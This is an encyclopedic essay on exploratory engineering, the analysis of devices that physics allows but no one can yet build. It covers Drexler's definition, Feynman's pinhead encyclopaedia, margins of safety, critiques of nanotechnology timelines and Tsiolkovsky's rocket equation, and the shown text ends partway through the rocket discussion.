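# Exploratory engineering: Drexler's definition and its extension to theoretical models of AI

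## What exploratory engineering is and where the term comes from

Exploratory engineering is the design and analysis of devices that known physical law allows but that nobody can yet make. Exploratory engineers draw up designs to learn what a future technology could do, rather than to guide manufacturing as ordinary engineers do, and may never expect to see the devices made. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who has spent most of his career on nanotechnology (in his use of the word, building things to atomic precision), coined the term in the 1980s. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard extended it to the mathematical study of artificial agents, though such study may never lead to a usable design.

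People did this kind of work long before it had a name. A short, clear example is a calculation the physicist Richard Feynman presented on 29 December 1959 at the American Physical Society's annual meeting at Caltech.

### Feynman's pinhead

In his published talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), Feynman asked why nobody could write all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch across. Enlarged 25,000 times in diameter, it would be about 130 feet wide and have roughly the same area as all the encyclopaedia's pages. The text would therefore fit if somebody could shrink it 25,000 times in each direction.

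Whether anyone could ever do that depends on the smallest mark on the page. Printers of the time reproduced pictures as halftones, patterns of fine dots whose varying size gives the shades of grey. The little dots in the Britannica were about 1/120 of an inch wide, which is also about the finest detail the eye can resolve. Feynman divided:

1/120 inch ÷ 25,000 ≈ 80 angstroms ≈ 32 atoms of an ordinary metal

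An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre. A dot 32 atoms across covers about 32 × 32, or roughly 1,000, atoms, which is easily enough for one dot to be slightly larger or smaller than its neighbour, as a halftone requires. If the division had given a width of half an atom, the scheme would have been impossible even with better tools.

Feynman got this far without a machine to do the writing. He admitted that no standard technique existed, but he suggested three methods. The first was to run the lenses of an electron microscope backwards to focus a beam of ions (electrically charged atoms) onto a tiny spot, then scan the spot across the metal in lines, like the beam in a television tube. The second was to draw metal ions through a screen with holes in the shape of the letters. The third was to shine light on a photoelectric surface, releasing electrons that would etch the pin, though he said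 he was not sure this would work. His main result did not depend on these methods, because each dot would still contain 1,000 atoms even if all three failed.

Feynman then considered storing text as a code of dots and dashes throughout the volume of a material, instead of as shrunken pages. He allowed a cube of 5 × 5 × 5 atoms, or 125 atoms, for each bit so that diffusion would not erase the information. He estimated that the world's books came to about 24 million volumes and contained about 10<sup>15</sup> bits. At around 100 atoms per bit, all this information would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He also had evidence that such densities are possible, because living cells store information in DNA at about 50 atoms per bit, fewer than he had allowed.

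### Allowed, buildable and built

Feynman's pinhead encyclopaedia needed no new physical laws. He contrasted it with anti-gravity, which he said would be possible only "if the laws are not what we think". A calculation can often settle whether physical law allows something, because the relevant laws and quantities are known in advance.

A judgment that physical law forbids something needs care, however, because the limit may apply only to one family of designs. The best electron microscopes of 1959 could resolve about 10 angstroms, and theorems seemed to show that they could do no better. Feynman pointed out that the theorems held only for lenses whose fields were steady and symmetrical about an axis, and asked why the field had to be symmetrical. The electron's wavelength in such a microscope was only a twentieth of an angstrom, so diffraction allowed much finer resolution.

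A thing may be allowed and still not be buildable, which here means that people can make it with the tools and methods available at the time in question. The date matters. Physical law allowed a pinhead encyclopaedia in 1859 as much as in 1959, but a claim that somebody can build one is always a claim about a particular year's workshops. It is also a claim about a particular part of the job. In 1959 the writing was out of reach, or at least nobody had shown otherwise. The reading was not. Feynman described how to take a plastic mould of the raised letters, coat it with silica, shadow the letters with gold, dissolve the plastic away and put what remained under an electron microscope, all with techniques in common use. (The American Physical Society, in a short history of the talk, has him conceding that both writing and reading the tiny text would need better instruments, in particular a hundredfold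 better electron microscope. In the talk he wanted the hundredfold improvement for other purposes, such as reading the coded version and looking directly at biological molecules.)

Some things are buildable but have not been built. Nobody had carried out Feynman's procedure for reading an encyclopaedia on a pinhead, because no such encyclopaedia existed. Other things go unbuilt because they cost too much or because nobody wants them. Feynman also mentioned, with some scorn, a device that was allowed, buildable and built. It was already on the market in 1959 and could write the Lord's Prayer on the head of a pin.

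Each claim needs its own evidence. Physics and arithmetic may show that a device is allowed. To show that it is buildable, someone has to know the tools and usually describe a sequence of operations that ends in the finished object. The object itself shows that someone has built it. It is easy to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for the next, and Feynman did this a little when he told his audience that the only reason for the delay was that people hadn't got around to it. His own hesitations about the tiny writing suggest that more than effort was missing.

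In 2007, scientists at the Technion in Haifa printed the entire Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead, an achievement that Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite alongside Feynman's calculation. The Bible is much shorter than a 24-volume encyclopaedia, so the group did not need to match the density Feynman had calculated. They did show that writing a whole book at such a scale had become ordinary, if difficult, laboratory work. Their work was evidence that such writing could be built, but Feynman had already shown by calculation in 1959 that the laws of physics allow it.

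### How Drexler came to name it

Drexler took up Feynman's theme about two decades later. In 1981 he published a technical paper on how engineered proteins could lead to atomically exact construction. His popular book *Engines of Creation* followed in 1986, the same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare people for such technologies. In the book's third chapter, he argued that we can foresee some of what future technology will be able to do, even though nobody can foresee what scientists will discover. He described the book as an attempt to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in future and what does not, according to conversation notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2015).

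The idea of exploratory engineering goes back to 1986, but it is less clear whether the phrase does. In *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), the historian of technology Patrick McCray writes that Drexler took pains, in *Engines* "and other writings", to present his work as exploratory engineering and not as scientific research. McCray does not say which of these writings used the phrase first.

Use of the term can be firmly dated to the spring of 1988, when Drexler, then a visiting scholar at Stanford University, taught a course there titled "Nanotechnology and Exploratory Engineering". Foresight Institute's newsletter *Foresight Update No 4* (15 October 1988) reports that the course ran for ten weeks, had about fifty students, and drew mostly on physics, chemistry, computation and engineering. In the same issue Thomas Donaldson, a programmer with an interest in molecular machines, wrote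 of Drexler's "exploratory engineering calculations" and warned that they were only approximations. Donaldson did not explain the phrase, which suggests that he expected readers to know it.

The other early use is more informative. Martin Rinard, a computer science graduate student who took the course, reviewed it alongside a notice of the book in *Drexler's Engines of Creation Probes Consequences of Design at the Nano Level*, published in CDA News, a trade newsletter for molecular designers. The main example was a mechanical computer made of molecular rods that slide in channels. Rinard reported that Drexler expected an electronic version to run many times faster but chose the mechanical one because it was easier to analyse. Drexler wanted a lower bound on the performance that the technology could reach.

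Rinard accepted that Drexler's devices would work if somebody built them, as long as the mathematical models were a reasonable approximation to reality, but he was far less sure that anyone could build them. Drexler proposed to do it with a series of assemblers (machines that position atoms), each building a more capable successor. Rinard found this plan plausible but too sketchy for him to tell whether anyone would manage it in the foreseeable future. Critics who knew far more chemistry later raised the same problem.

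These two 1988 publications are the earliest securely dated uses in print. They predate Drexler's essay "Exploring Future Technologies", which Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite for the term. The essay appeared in *Doing Science*, a collection that the literary agent John Brockman edited for a circle of intellectuals called the Reality Club. The book is dated 1991, though Publishers Weekly reviewed it in December 1990. A Foresight Institute reading list described the essay as an account of the exploratory engineering approach, so it is probably an early explanation of the method under that name, but it is less likely to be the origin of the phrase.

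The essay may be older than 1991. An earlier Reality Club volume came out in 1988, and the Publishers Weekly notice, *The Reality Club* (1988), lists "future technologies" among its subjects, which would fit Drexler's piece. However, librarians catalogued Brockman's *Doing science* (1991) as a collection of "original articles", which suggests the essay was new. Neither clue is decisive. If the essay did appear in the 1988 volume, it dates from the same year as the course and the reviews, and the phrase entered print in several places at about the same time.

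### One activity, two names, and a wider use

In its 1988 newsletter, the Foresight Institute told people who asked about the Stanford course that Drexler was working on a technical book. That book, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992. It grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and replaced the broad sketches of *Engines* with calculations. Drexler now called the activity as a whole "theoretical applied science", a more academic name for the same thing. "Engineering" draws attention to the designs, while the newer name puts the work beside theoretical physics, where it is normal to study a system without building it. The older phrase survived. The Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history of the organisation, places the coining of "exploratory engineering" in this period, some years too late.

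In 2009 Drexler returned to the subject in a blog post, "Exploratory Engineering: Applying the predictive power of science to future technologies". According to the extract in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he compared exploratory engineering to conceptual design, the first phase of an ordinary engineering project, in which a team works out the general form of a thing before drawing its parts. Exploratory engineering differs in purpose, since no later phases follow.

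The post soon found readers among people who were thinking about AI. LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, had an entry on the subject by January 2010. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010) repeats Drexler's comparison with conceptual design and adds that the method can show how capabilities that seem absurd might be achievable. It lists the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems might improve themselves at an accelerating rate, as a related topic. Nobody there had yet redefined the term, but people interested mainly in AI rather than molecular technology were now using it.

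Drexler himself applied the term only to physical things. In his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), he preferred the name "atomically precise manufacturing" for the technology he had once called nanotechnology, because by then people also used "nanotechnology" for many other kinds of small-scale work. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, quotes him describing exploratory engineering as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". "Timeless" is a strong word, but it fits Feynman's example of writing on the head of a pin, since the number of atoms in a dot does not depend on who is in the laboratory, or when.

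Muehlhauser and Hibbard published their article a year later, in 2014. Muehlhauser was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that used mathematics to study the risks of advanced AI. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had published proofs about how idealised agents behave. They took Feynman's encyclopaedia as their first example of exploratory engineering, credited Drexler with the name, and said they were pushing the concept "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition". They applied it to a set of theoretical models of AI, which they granted might never lead to useful designs. Since then the term has had two meanings. Drexler's sense covers physical devices under established physics, and the extended sense also covers the formal analysis of hypothetical agents.

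How large a step "a bit beyond" was depends on how analysing a mathematical agent differs from analysing a physical device. Feynman could answer his question because atoms have a known size. A hypothetical agent is a decision-maker specified by equations, with nothing in it to measure. Its behaviour follows from its definition, so a proof about it can be more certain than any estimate about metal or molecules. The uncertainty is about whether an AI system that somebody has built is an instance of the agent in the proof, which is much harder to check than whether the text on a pinhead is the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

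## Drexler's definition and the argument it rests on

Drexler explained the original meaning of exploratory engineering most fully in Appendix A of *Nanosystems* (1992), "Methodological Issues in Theoretical Applied Science". The rest of the book analyses molecular-scale bearings, gears, computers and whole factories. Nobody could make any of them at the time, so readers had good reason to ask what such an analysis could establish.

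### What the definition requires

Exploratory engineers may use only established physics. Drexler stated this as two rules for rejecting proposals. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher who later worked with him on designs for molecular factories, quotes both in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Under the weaker rule, a device fails if it would break a known law, such as the second law of thermodynamics (which forbids an engine that runs on the heat of its surroundings alone). Under the stricter rule, which Drexler adopted in the book, a proposal also fails if it lacks adequate support, for instance because it needs a material stronger than any that people know or that accepted physical models describe. Such a material may exist, but the exploratory engineer makes no claim about devices that depend on it.

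Drexler dropped the requirement that anybody be able to make the device with present tools. In the blog extract that Futurismic printed, he pointed to rocket engineers of the early twentieth century, who could not yet make large aluminium vehicles but could estimate fairly well how strong and heavy they would be. He also had a practical reason. As he explained in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013), the tools of the day forced a choice between devices that chemists might make in a laboratory and devices that they could model reliably on a computer.

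Living cells and chemists can both make proteins, but a protein's shape is hard to predict. It is a floppy chain that folds up in water, and its final shape depends on a close balance of competing energies, so a small error in the model can give the wrong shape. The same error makes almost no difference for a stiff lattice of strong bonds, like diamond, because the lattice can hardly bend into any other shape. Drexler admitted that these stiff structures would be among the hardest to synthesise.

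Designers who accept this trade give up performance and choose whatever they can analyse with most confidence. This is why the sliding-rod computer that Drexler's Stanford students heard about in 1988 was slow. The results are therefore lower bounds on what the technology can do, and a cleverer design may do better.

Lower bounds are also easier to establish than upper bounds. One sound design for a crane that lifts ten tonnes shows that cranes can lift at least ten tonnes. An engineer would have to rule out every possible design to show that no crane could lift more than twenty.

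The exploratory engineer's final product is knowledge. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler described the aim as showing the possibility of a class of "as-yet unrealizable devices". The philosopher Otávio Bueno quotes the phrase in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, his study of Drexler's later quarrel with the chemist Richard Smalley. Bueno sees some irony in an engineer who produces only theoretical artefacts, but he compares the work to the interpretation of quantum mechanics, where people ask what the world could be like if the theory is true and do not expect to produce new experimental results.

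Drexler wrote that in an ideal world, theoretical applied science would take up a tiny fraction of the effort that goes into theory, experiment or engineering. Phoenix thought this too modest and called theoretical applied science the only rigorous way for scientific results to reach engineers. Phoenix's claim seems too strong, since engineers often take up new science by building and testing a prototype.

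### Why an engineering claim can be firmer than a theory

Drexler argued that a claim about an unbuilt machine can be more certain than the science behind it, because scientists and engineers want different things from the same physics. In *Radical Abundance*, which Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* quotes at length, he described inquiry and design as running in opposite directions. Scientists start with physical things, describe them, and work up to general theories. Engineers start with an abstract idea of a system and work down to physical parts. The same person may do both in one day, but the two activities have different standards of success. Physicists who build a particle collider are doing engineering, and chemical engineers run experiments to improve a yield.

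Scientists want a theory that is exactly right over as wide a range as possible. Newton's mechanics gives exact predictions for every mass and every motion, so precise measurements could eventually show that it was wrong. But an engineer who uses it to design a crane needs to know only that the crane will not fall over.

A cable in a bridge makes a simple example. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an engineer calculates that the load will put the cable under a stress of 300 megapascals (MPa, or millions of newtons per square metre), but trusts this figure only to within 30%. The steel breaks at about 1,500 MPa, give or take 20%. A physicist would think both figures poor. The engineer takes the worst case of each:

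highest stress: 300 × 1.3 = 390 MPa

lowest breaking stress: 1,500 × 0.8 = 1,200 MPa

Since 390 is less than 1,200, the cable will hold. The ratio of its strength to its load could be anywhere from about 3 to nearly 9, but the engineer only needs to know that the cable will hold, which is true across that whole range.

The larger the margin, the less accurate the engineer's figures need to be. If *k* is the breaking stress divided by the calculated stress, and both figures may be wrong by the same fraction, the cable is safe as long as that fraction stays below (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). In the example *k* is 5, so each figure could be off by almost two-thirds in the unfavorable direction and the cable would still hold. If the calculated stress were 1,000 MPa instead, *k* would be 1.5 and the tolerance only 20%. With the original errors, the stress might then reach 1,300 MPa in a cable that might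 break at 1,200 MPa, so the engineer could not guarantee that it would hold.

Engineers also gain from having several possible answers, while scientists do not. At most one of three rival theories of the same thing can be right, but three plausible designs for a pump may all work, and the project needs only one. Drexler covers this point in a part of the appendix headed "Unique answers (and confidence from 'uncertainty')". If each design has an independent 60% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The gain is smaller when the designs share a doubtful assumption, because they may then all fail together.

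Drexler's contrast makes exploratory engineering look better than it is in one respect. He observed that a single successful design can validate a concept, however many earlier versions have failed. Ordinary engineers get that success by building things, and they have learned how wide to make their margins partly from things that broke. Exploratory engineers can test a material or a component, but never the whole device. They have to make up for that by analysis alone, so their conclusions are only as reliable as the analysis.

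### From a design on paper to a device that would work

A designer needs more than a few satisfied inequalities to conclude that a device is possible. The full argument runs:

1. Physicists know the laws that govern matter under the conditions in which the device would operate.
2. The errors in the engineer's models stay within known limits.
3. The margins of safety are wide enough to cover those errors.
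4. The parts work together as a system.
5. Therefore the device would work if somebody built it.

Few people dispute the premise about physical law, at least for machines at ordinary temperatures and speeds. Physicists have not yet reconciled general relativity with quantum mechanics, but the computer scientist Michael Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, expects a theory that reconciles them to matter in practice only under extreme conditions beyond the reach of present physics. He grants that nobody can be certain of this without the final theory, but he expects the basic principles of modern physics to remain a sound guide to what computers could become for at least many decades.

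Limiting the errors in a model is harder. Physicists have had the equations for electrons in molecules since the 1920s, but nobody can solve them exactly except in the simplest cases, so chemists work with approximations. A designer may therefore know the laws and still not know what follows from them. Drexler's remedy was to choose designs for which the approximations are good. Besides stiff structures, he recommended well-understood reactions and machinery that restricts how the reacting molecules can move or turn, which reduces the number of ways the model can be wrong.

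The margin a design needs depends on how much an error changes the result. For the cable, a load 10% heavier means 10% more stress. Errors can have a much larger effect in calculations about heat. Molecules constantly jostle, and occasionally a part picks up enough energy to jump the energy barrier that keeps it in its proper place. The chance of a jump falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Drexler wanted barriers of at least about 50 times *kT*, the natural unit for the energy of thermal motion, which makes the relevant factor e<sup>−50</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>. If the true barrier is only 45 *kT*, or 10% lower, the part jumps about 150 times as often. A design can tolerate that increase only if jumps were extremely rare to begin with.

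Each inequality covers one way for the device to fail, so a designer who overlooks a way of failing has no margin against it. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, correctly calculated that it could withstand its traffic and the steady pressure of high winds. But in November 1940 it twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, because the moving deck and the air reinforced each other's motion in a way the engineers had not analysed.

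Drexler wrote that unproblematic components can be enough to give a system surprising abilities, and he pointed out that most engineering innovations, surprising or not, involve no new scientific principle. Both points are fair, but parts that are unproblematic individually can heat, shake or contaminate one another, and the chances of failure add up. If a device has twenty essential parts, each with an independent 95% chance of working as designed, the whole device has a 36% chance of working. If each part has a 99.9% chance, the device has a 98% chance. Confidence that would be ample for one part may therefore be far too low for a factory with many parts.

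For the same reason, a detailed design is better evidence than an outline. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) ask designers to describe every important component and operation closely enough for competent engineers to evaluate it. Merkle had earlier listed fourteen questions that a serious proposal for a molecular assembler should answer. They include which reactions occur at the tip of the tool, how molecules get to and from it, where the power comes from, and what barrier, if any, separates the inside of the machine from the outside.

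Phoenix and Drexler place the burden of proof differently when nobody can find a mistake in such a design. Phoenix put it on the critics. He wrote that scientists should look for specific errors and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try the idea. He added that a scientist who says molecular manufacturing cannot work, without naming an error, is probably behaving improperly. He is right that a bare assertion of impossibility is not an argument. But Drexler's stricter rule puts the burden on the designer, since a proposal without adequate support fails even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Under that rule, a critic can object that the designer has not shown how large the model's errors could be, without first finding an actual error.

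### Models as evidence of possibility

Philosophers of science have only recently begun to examine how a model can justify the claim that something is possible. In the essay collection *Modeling the Possible* (2025), Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "possible". Something is epistemically possible if what we know does not rule it out, and objectively possible if the world really could be that way. The difference matters because ignorance makes more things epistemically possible. People who know no chemistry, for example, can rule out very little. The philosopher John Norton objects to claims of epistemic possibility because they let people who know too little assert possibilities when they should say nothing.

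Exploratory engineers claim that their designs are objectively possible. Drexler's weaker rule cannot support that claim by itself, because a design that breaks no known law may just be one that nobody understands well enough to refute. The stricter rule takes the argument further by requiring positive support.

In their chapter of the collection, Ylwa Sjölin Wirling and Till Grüne-Yanoff review three ways people might come to know that something is possible. The first is imagination, which is far too permissive if nothing constrains it, because people easily imagine impossible things. The second is background knowledge, especially of natural laws. Philosophers disagree about how much is enough. Some hold that a scientific theory we have good reason to accept must imply that the thing is possible. Others, including Bueno and Scott Shalkowski, require only that nothing in the relevant body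 of knowledge suggests that it is impossible. The third is similarity. If one thing has happened, something relevantly like it could happen too.

Drexler relied on background knowledge from textbook physics and on similarity to ribosomes, the structures in living cells that build proteins by adding molecular building blocks in a sequence set by genetic instructions. He noted that ribosomes already perform each of the basic operations that atomically precise manufacturing would need, though in a very different setting. Ribosomes work in water with flexible parts, while Drexler's factories would use stiff ones. How much the comparison supports his argument depends on how much these differences matter.

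In another chapter, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, proposes a different way to think about models, based on the contrast between what might be the case and what somebody can do. A carpenter who has built one good cabinet has shown that he can build cabinets, and we can see this without a theory of possible cabinets. Nordmann thinks some models demonstrate an ability in the same way. His main scientific example is a simulation by Uzi Landman, a physicist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. When Landman brought a nickel tip close to a gold surface in the simulation, gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when he pulled it away, a gold wire a few atoms wide formed behind it. He had not expected gold to behave this way. Some years later, experimenters made such wires in the laboratory.

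Landman's wire is encouraging for exploratory engineers, because a model of atoms correctly predicted something that nobody had yet made. It is only one case, though, and people remember it because it succeeded. Nordmann also mentions architects' models that nobody can turn into buildings because steel and glass behave too differently from cardboard and paper. Whether a real material behaves like the simulated one depends on the model's accuracy, so exploratory engineers still need to limit the model's errors.

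### The route as a further premise

A device that would work if somebody built it may still be impossible to build. To conclude that people could build it, an engineer needs another premise, that some sequence of steps leads from present tools to the finished device, with each step feasible for people who have completed the earlier ones.

Evolution offers a close parallel. In the collection edited by Knuuttila and colleagues, the philosopher Marcel Weber discusses which forms of life a population can reach by mutation. A viable organism may be out of reach because its ancestors would have to include a form that could not live. Engineers have more freedom, since a half-finished machine does not have to survive on its own, but every way to build a stable, working device may still require something they cannot make.

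Freitas and Merkle treat this problem as part of the designer's job. They distinguish three meanings of "buildable". The broadest covers any design that breaks no known physical law and that somebody with the right tools could make. The narrowest covers only designs that somebody could build today with existing equipment. Freitas and Merkle aim for the one in between, which covers designs that people could build with foreseeable extensions of current technology.

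Freitas and Merkle plan a route to advanced machines by what they call backward chaining. A designer starts with the machine that people eventually want, asks what simpler machine could make it, then asks what could make that one, until reaching a step that a laboratory can already carry out. They chose their own assembler design because it would probably fall in the middle of such a chain. It is simpler than many earlier designs and should be easier to make, yet capable enough to build better successors. Simplicity may also make a design easier to analyse, but a designer who must also consider how the machine will be built cannot choose a structure merely because it is easy to model.

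In the last part of *Nanosystems*, Drexler works backward from factories that make diamond-like materials, through simpler and softer machines working in liquid, to the assembly of the first molecular building blocks. He kept this route separate from his analysis of the machines, and it needs separate evidence. A reader can accept the analysis of the machines but doubt the route, as Rinard did in 1988. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, likewise accepts that people will be able to make working machines on the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them, but this does not commit him to Drexler's way of making them.

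A route can also fail for lack of money. The computer scientist Nick Szabo discusses this problem in *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), an early essay on Drexler's method. He borrows Tim May's phrase "product desert" for the stretch between present technology and molecular nanotechnology. If nothing along the way is worth selling, a technically sound path may attract no one.

### How it differs from its neighbours

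Szabo wrote his essay to explain why nanotechnologists only talked about nanotechnology instead of doing it, a question they were often asked. He replied that they wanted to find out what people could and could not build, rather than bring out a product. An ordinary engineer has to think about cost, manufacture and competition from better designs, so she will probably lose the contract if she doubles the weight of every part to be safe. An exploratory engineer can add the same safety margin, and it will only slightly lower the performance she estimates.

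Exploratory engineering also differs from predicting what scientists will discover. Szabo excluded the design of wormholes, hypothetical tunnels through space and time, because he judged physicists' theory of them too new to support engineering. He also excluded a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because it would need a predictive theory that scientists did not have in the 1960s and still did not have in 1994.

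The weather is the more instructive case because the basic physics of air, water and heat is long established. Long-range forecasts still fail, largely because small errors in today's measurements grow beyond useful limits. A bridge designer can avoid this problem by choosing a structure in which small errors stay small, but forecasters cannot choose how the atmosphere behaves.

Szabo conceded that many people thought poorly of exploratory engineering because it looked like science fiction. A novelist and an exploratory engineer could describe the same spaceship, but the novelist only has to make readers imagine it. The engineer has to state its masses, forces, temperatures and materials, so anyone with the right training can check them and may find, for example, that the ship would melt.

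He thought theoretical computer science was the field closest to exploratory engineering, and he described it as a special case of theoretical applied science and its first major academic form. Theoretical computer scientists study what is easy, hard or impossible for a computer, and leave building one to others. They start from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of computation, while exploratory engineers start from well-tested laws of physics. The comparison works well for lower bounds on performance. A programmer who finds a fast method for sorting a list shows that computers can sort at least that fast, just as a sound design shows that a technology can perform at least as well as the design.

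The likeness weakens beyond that point. Computer scientists can prove that no method of a given kind will ever do better because they have defined exactly what counts as a method, but nobody has a complete mathematical definition of "every possible machine". Their theorems also hold exactly for the Turing machine, regardless of how real computers behave, while an exploratory engineer's results are estimates about real matter. Szabo's aim of establishing what people cannot build is therefore more ambitious than Drexler's search for lower bounds.

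Exploratory engineering is most often confused with forecasting, because both concern the future. Szabo insisted that exploratory engineers show what can happen and do not predict what will. He wanted their results considered alongside other options for the future, such as using fewer resources or slowing population growth. He also called projections of more than fifty years complete nonsense at best if they ignored such results. That does not follow, because although forecasters should know which technologies are possible, they cannot include one in a projection without some idea of whether or when anyone will develop it.

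Szabo's own financial sketches show how soon extra assumptions are needed. One of his "exploratory business plans", for mining gold on Mars, assumed that Martian ores would be as rich as those of prehistoric Earth. Physical law allows such ores, but nobody had found any, so his figures depended on somebody finding them.

### Possible, but when?

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Drexler mainly over timing. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he accepted that physical law allows a full molecular manufacturing technology, praised *Nanosystems*, and thought that little in it was likely to be very wrong. But he objected that none of this helps much in predicting how soon the technology will come. Drexler's conclusions are equally consistent with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries before it reaches the limits he described, and with growth slowing to a tenth of that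 rate and continuing for thousands of years.

Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, people had come between 10% and 30% of the way, without noticeable acceleration, so one to three centuries remained. A straight-line calculation from his percentages gives roughly 60 to 240 years, a little sooner than he said. More importantly, the percentages are guesses, and the physics of the finished machines could not correct them. A reader replied that the estimate might hold if human minds did all the work, but that advanced machine intelligence could speed it up. They disagreed about the pace of research, which exploratory engineering does not measure.

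Drexler has agreed with much of this. The Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions* (2014) describes a talk he gave in Oxford in January 2014. He said that "the time required to get from here to these technologies is unknown", so he warned policy-makers not to rely on atomically precise manufacturing to solve climate change or resource shortages. A few months earlier, he had written that the path would not be short and that revolutionary results would not come quickly. Open Philanthropy looked into the subject and found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when, if ever, that might happen.

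Hanson also objected to a narrower claim, about the speed of change. In *Radical Abundance* Drexler suggested that the technology, once it arrived, could change the world at the speed of the internet, and he worried that the first country to get it might gain a sudden military advantage. This doesn't contradict his statement that nobody knows how long the path to the technology is, because it concerns only the pace of change near the end. But Hanson found no argument for it beyond the fact that a finished molecular factory could make things quickly. He replied that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly too, and that this hardly meant the first nation with any industry could take over the world.

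## Spaceflight and computing: analysis that came before the machine

People have since built many of the machines that earlier designers could only analyse, so we can check exploratory engineering against history. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler used the example of Leonardo da Vinci, whose designs from around the end of the fifteenth century included sound gears and bearings but unsound aircraft. Drexler's explanation was that Leonardo understood the geometry of levers and wheels, so he could work out how a train of gears would move before anyone built it, but he could not work out whether a wing would lift a man because nobody yet had a science of aerodynamics.

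Leonardo expected pilots to fly by flapping heavy wings with their arms and legs, but human muscles are far too weak for that. Muscle power was enough in 1977, when the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor, an aircraft of about 70 pounds with a fixed 96-foot wing, around a course of more than a mile. Human-powered flight was physically possible in Leonardo's day too, but his drawings were not evidence of that.

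Leonardo's bearings would have met Drexler's stricter rule, which requires positive support from established science, and his wings would have failed it. But the rule would have been harder to apply then than it is now, because Leonardo had studied birds for years and may well have thought he understood how they flew.

### Why rockets have stages

Drexler's favourite success is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a largely self-taught Russian schoolteacher who published a theory of space rockets in 1903. According to a Fourmilab review of *Radical Abundance*, Drexler cites it there as a masterpiece of exploratory engineering. Readers need the theory's central equation to judge how good it was.

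A rocket speeds up by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass *m* expels a small mass *dm* of gas at a speed *u*, measured from the rocket. The gas carries momentum backwards, so the rocket gains the same amount forwards. If *dv* is its gain in speed, then

*m* *dv* = *u* *dm*

A kilogram of gas therefore adds more speed to a nearly empty rocket than to a full one. Adding up all the small gains, from the launch mass *m*<sub>0</sub> down to the final mass *m*<sub>1</sub>, gives the rocket equation:

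*v* = *u* ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>), or *m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>*v*/*u*</sup>

The exponential makes spaceflight hard. To double its final speed, a rocket has to square its mass ratio.

A rocket needs about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit. The orbital speed is only about 7.8 km/s, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance on the way. Good engines burning hydrogen and oxygen expel gas at about 4.4 km/s, so

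*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>9.4/4.4</sup> ≈ 8.5

Less than 12% of the launch mass can reach orbit, including the tanks and engines as well as the cargo. Suppose the tanks and engines make up 12% of a stage's mass, not counting what the stage carries. A single-stage rocket with no cargo would then reach 4.4 × ln(1/0.12), or about 9.3 km/s, which is just short of what it needs to reach orbit.

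If two stages supply 4.7 km/s each, each needs a mass ratio of only 2.9, so 34% of the combined starting mass of the stage and its load is left when the fuel runs out. Subtracting the stage's tanks and engines leaves about 25% for the load. The first stage's load is the second stage with its cargo, so the cargo is about 25% of 25%, or roughly 6.5% of the launch mass. A 100-tonne rocket would drop nine tonnes of empty tanks and engines halfway through its acceleration and deliver about six and a half tonnes to orbit.

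The engines, fuel and materials are the same in both designs, but only the two-stage rocket has a margin of safety:

| Tanks and engines, as a share of each stage | Cargo with one stage | Cargo with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.1% of launch mass | 8.2% of launch mass |
| 12% | none | 6.5% |
| 16% | none | 4.8% |
| 20% | none | 3.2% |

If the tanks and engines turn out two-thirds heavier than planned, at 20% instead of 12%, the two-stage rocket still carries half its intended cargo. A designer can therefore be confident that the rocket will reach orbit without knowing exactly how much a tank will weigh.

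### What Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903

Tsiolkovsky's *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) begins by ruling out balloons and cannons as ways to reach great heights. A balloon that could lift a one-kilogram instrument to 27 km would need an envelope a fifth as heavy as cigarette paper. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could fire a shell to 300 km, but everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times its normal weight while in the barrel.

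He then derived the rocket equation. To use it, he needed the exhaust speed of the engine he had in mind. Nobody had measured it, so he calculated it from chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen release 3,825 kilocalories for each kilogram of water they form. If all that energy became motion, the water would leave the rocket at 5,700 metres per second. At that exhaust speed, a rocket carrying three times its empty mass in propellant could almost reach orbital speed, and one carrying six times could almost leave the Earth for good.

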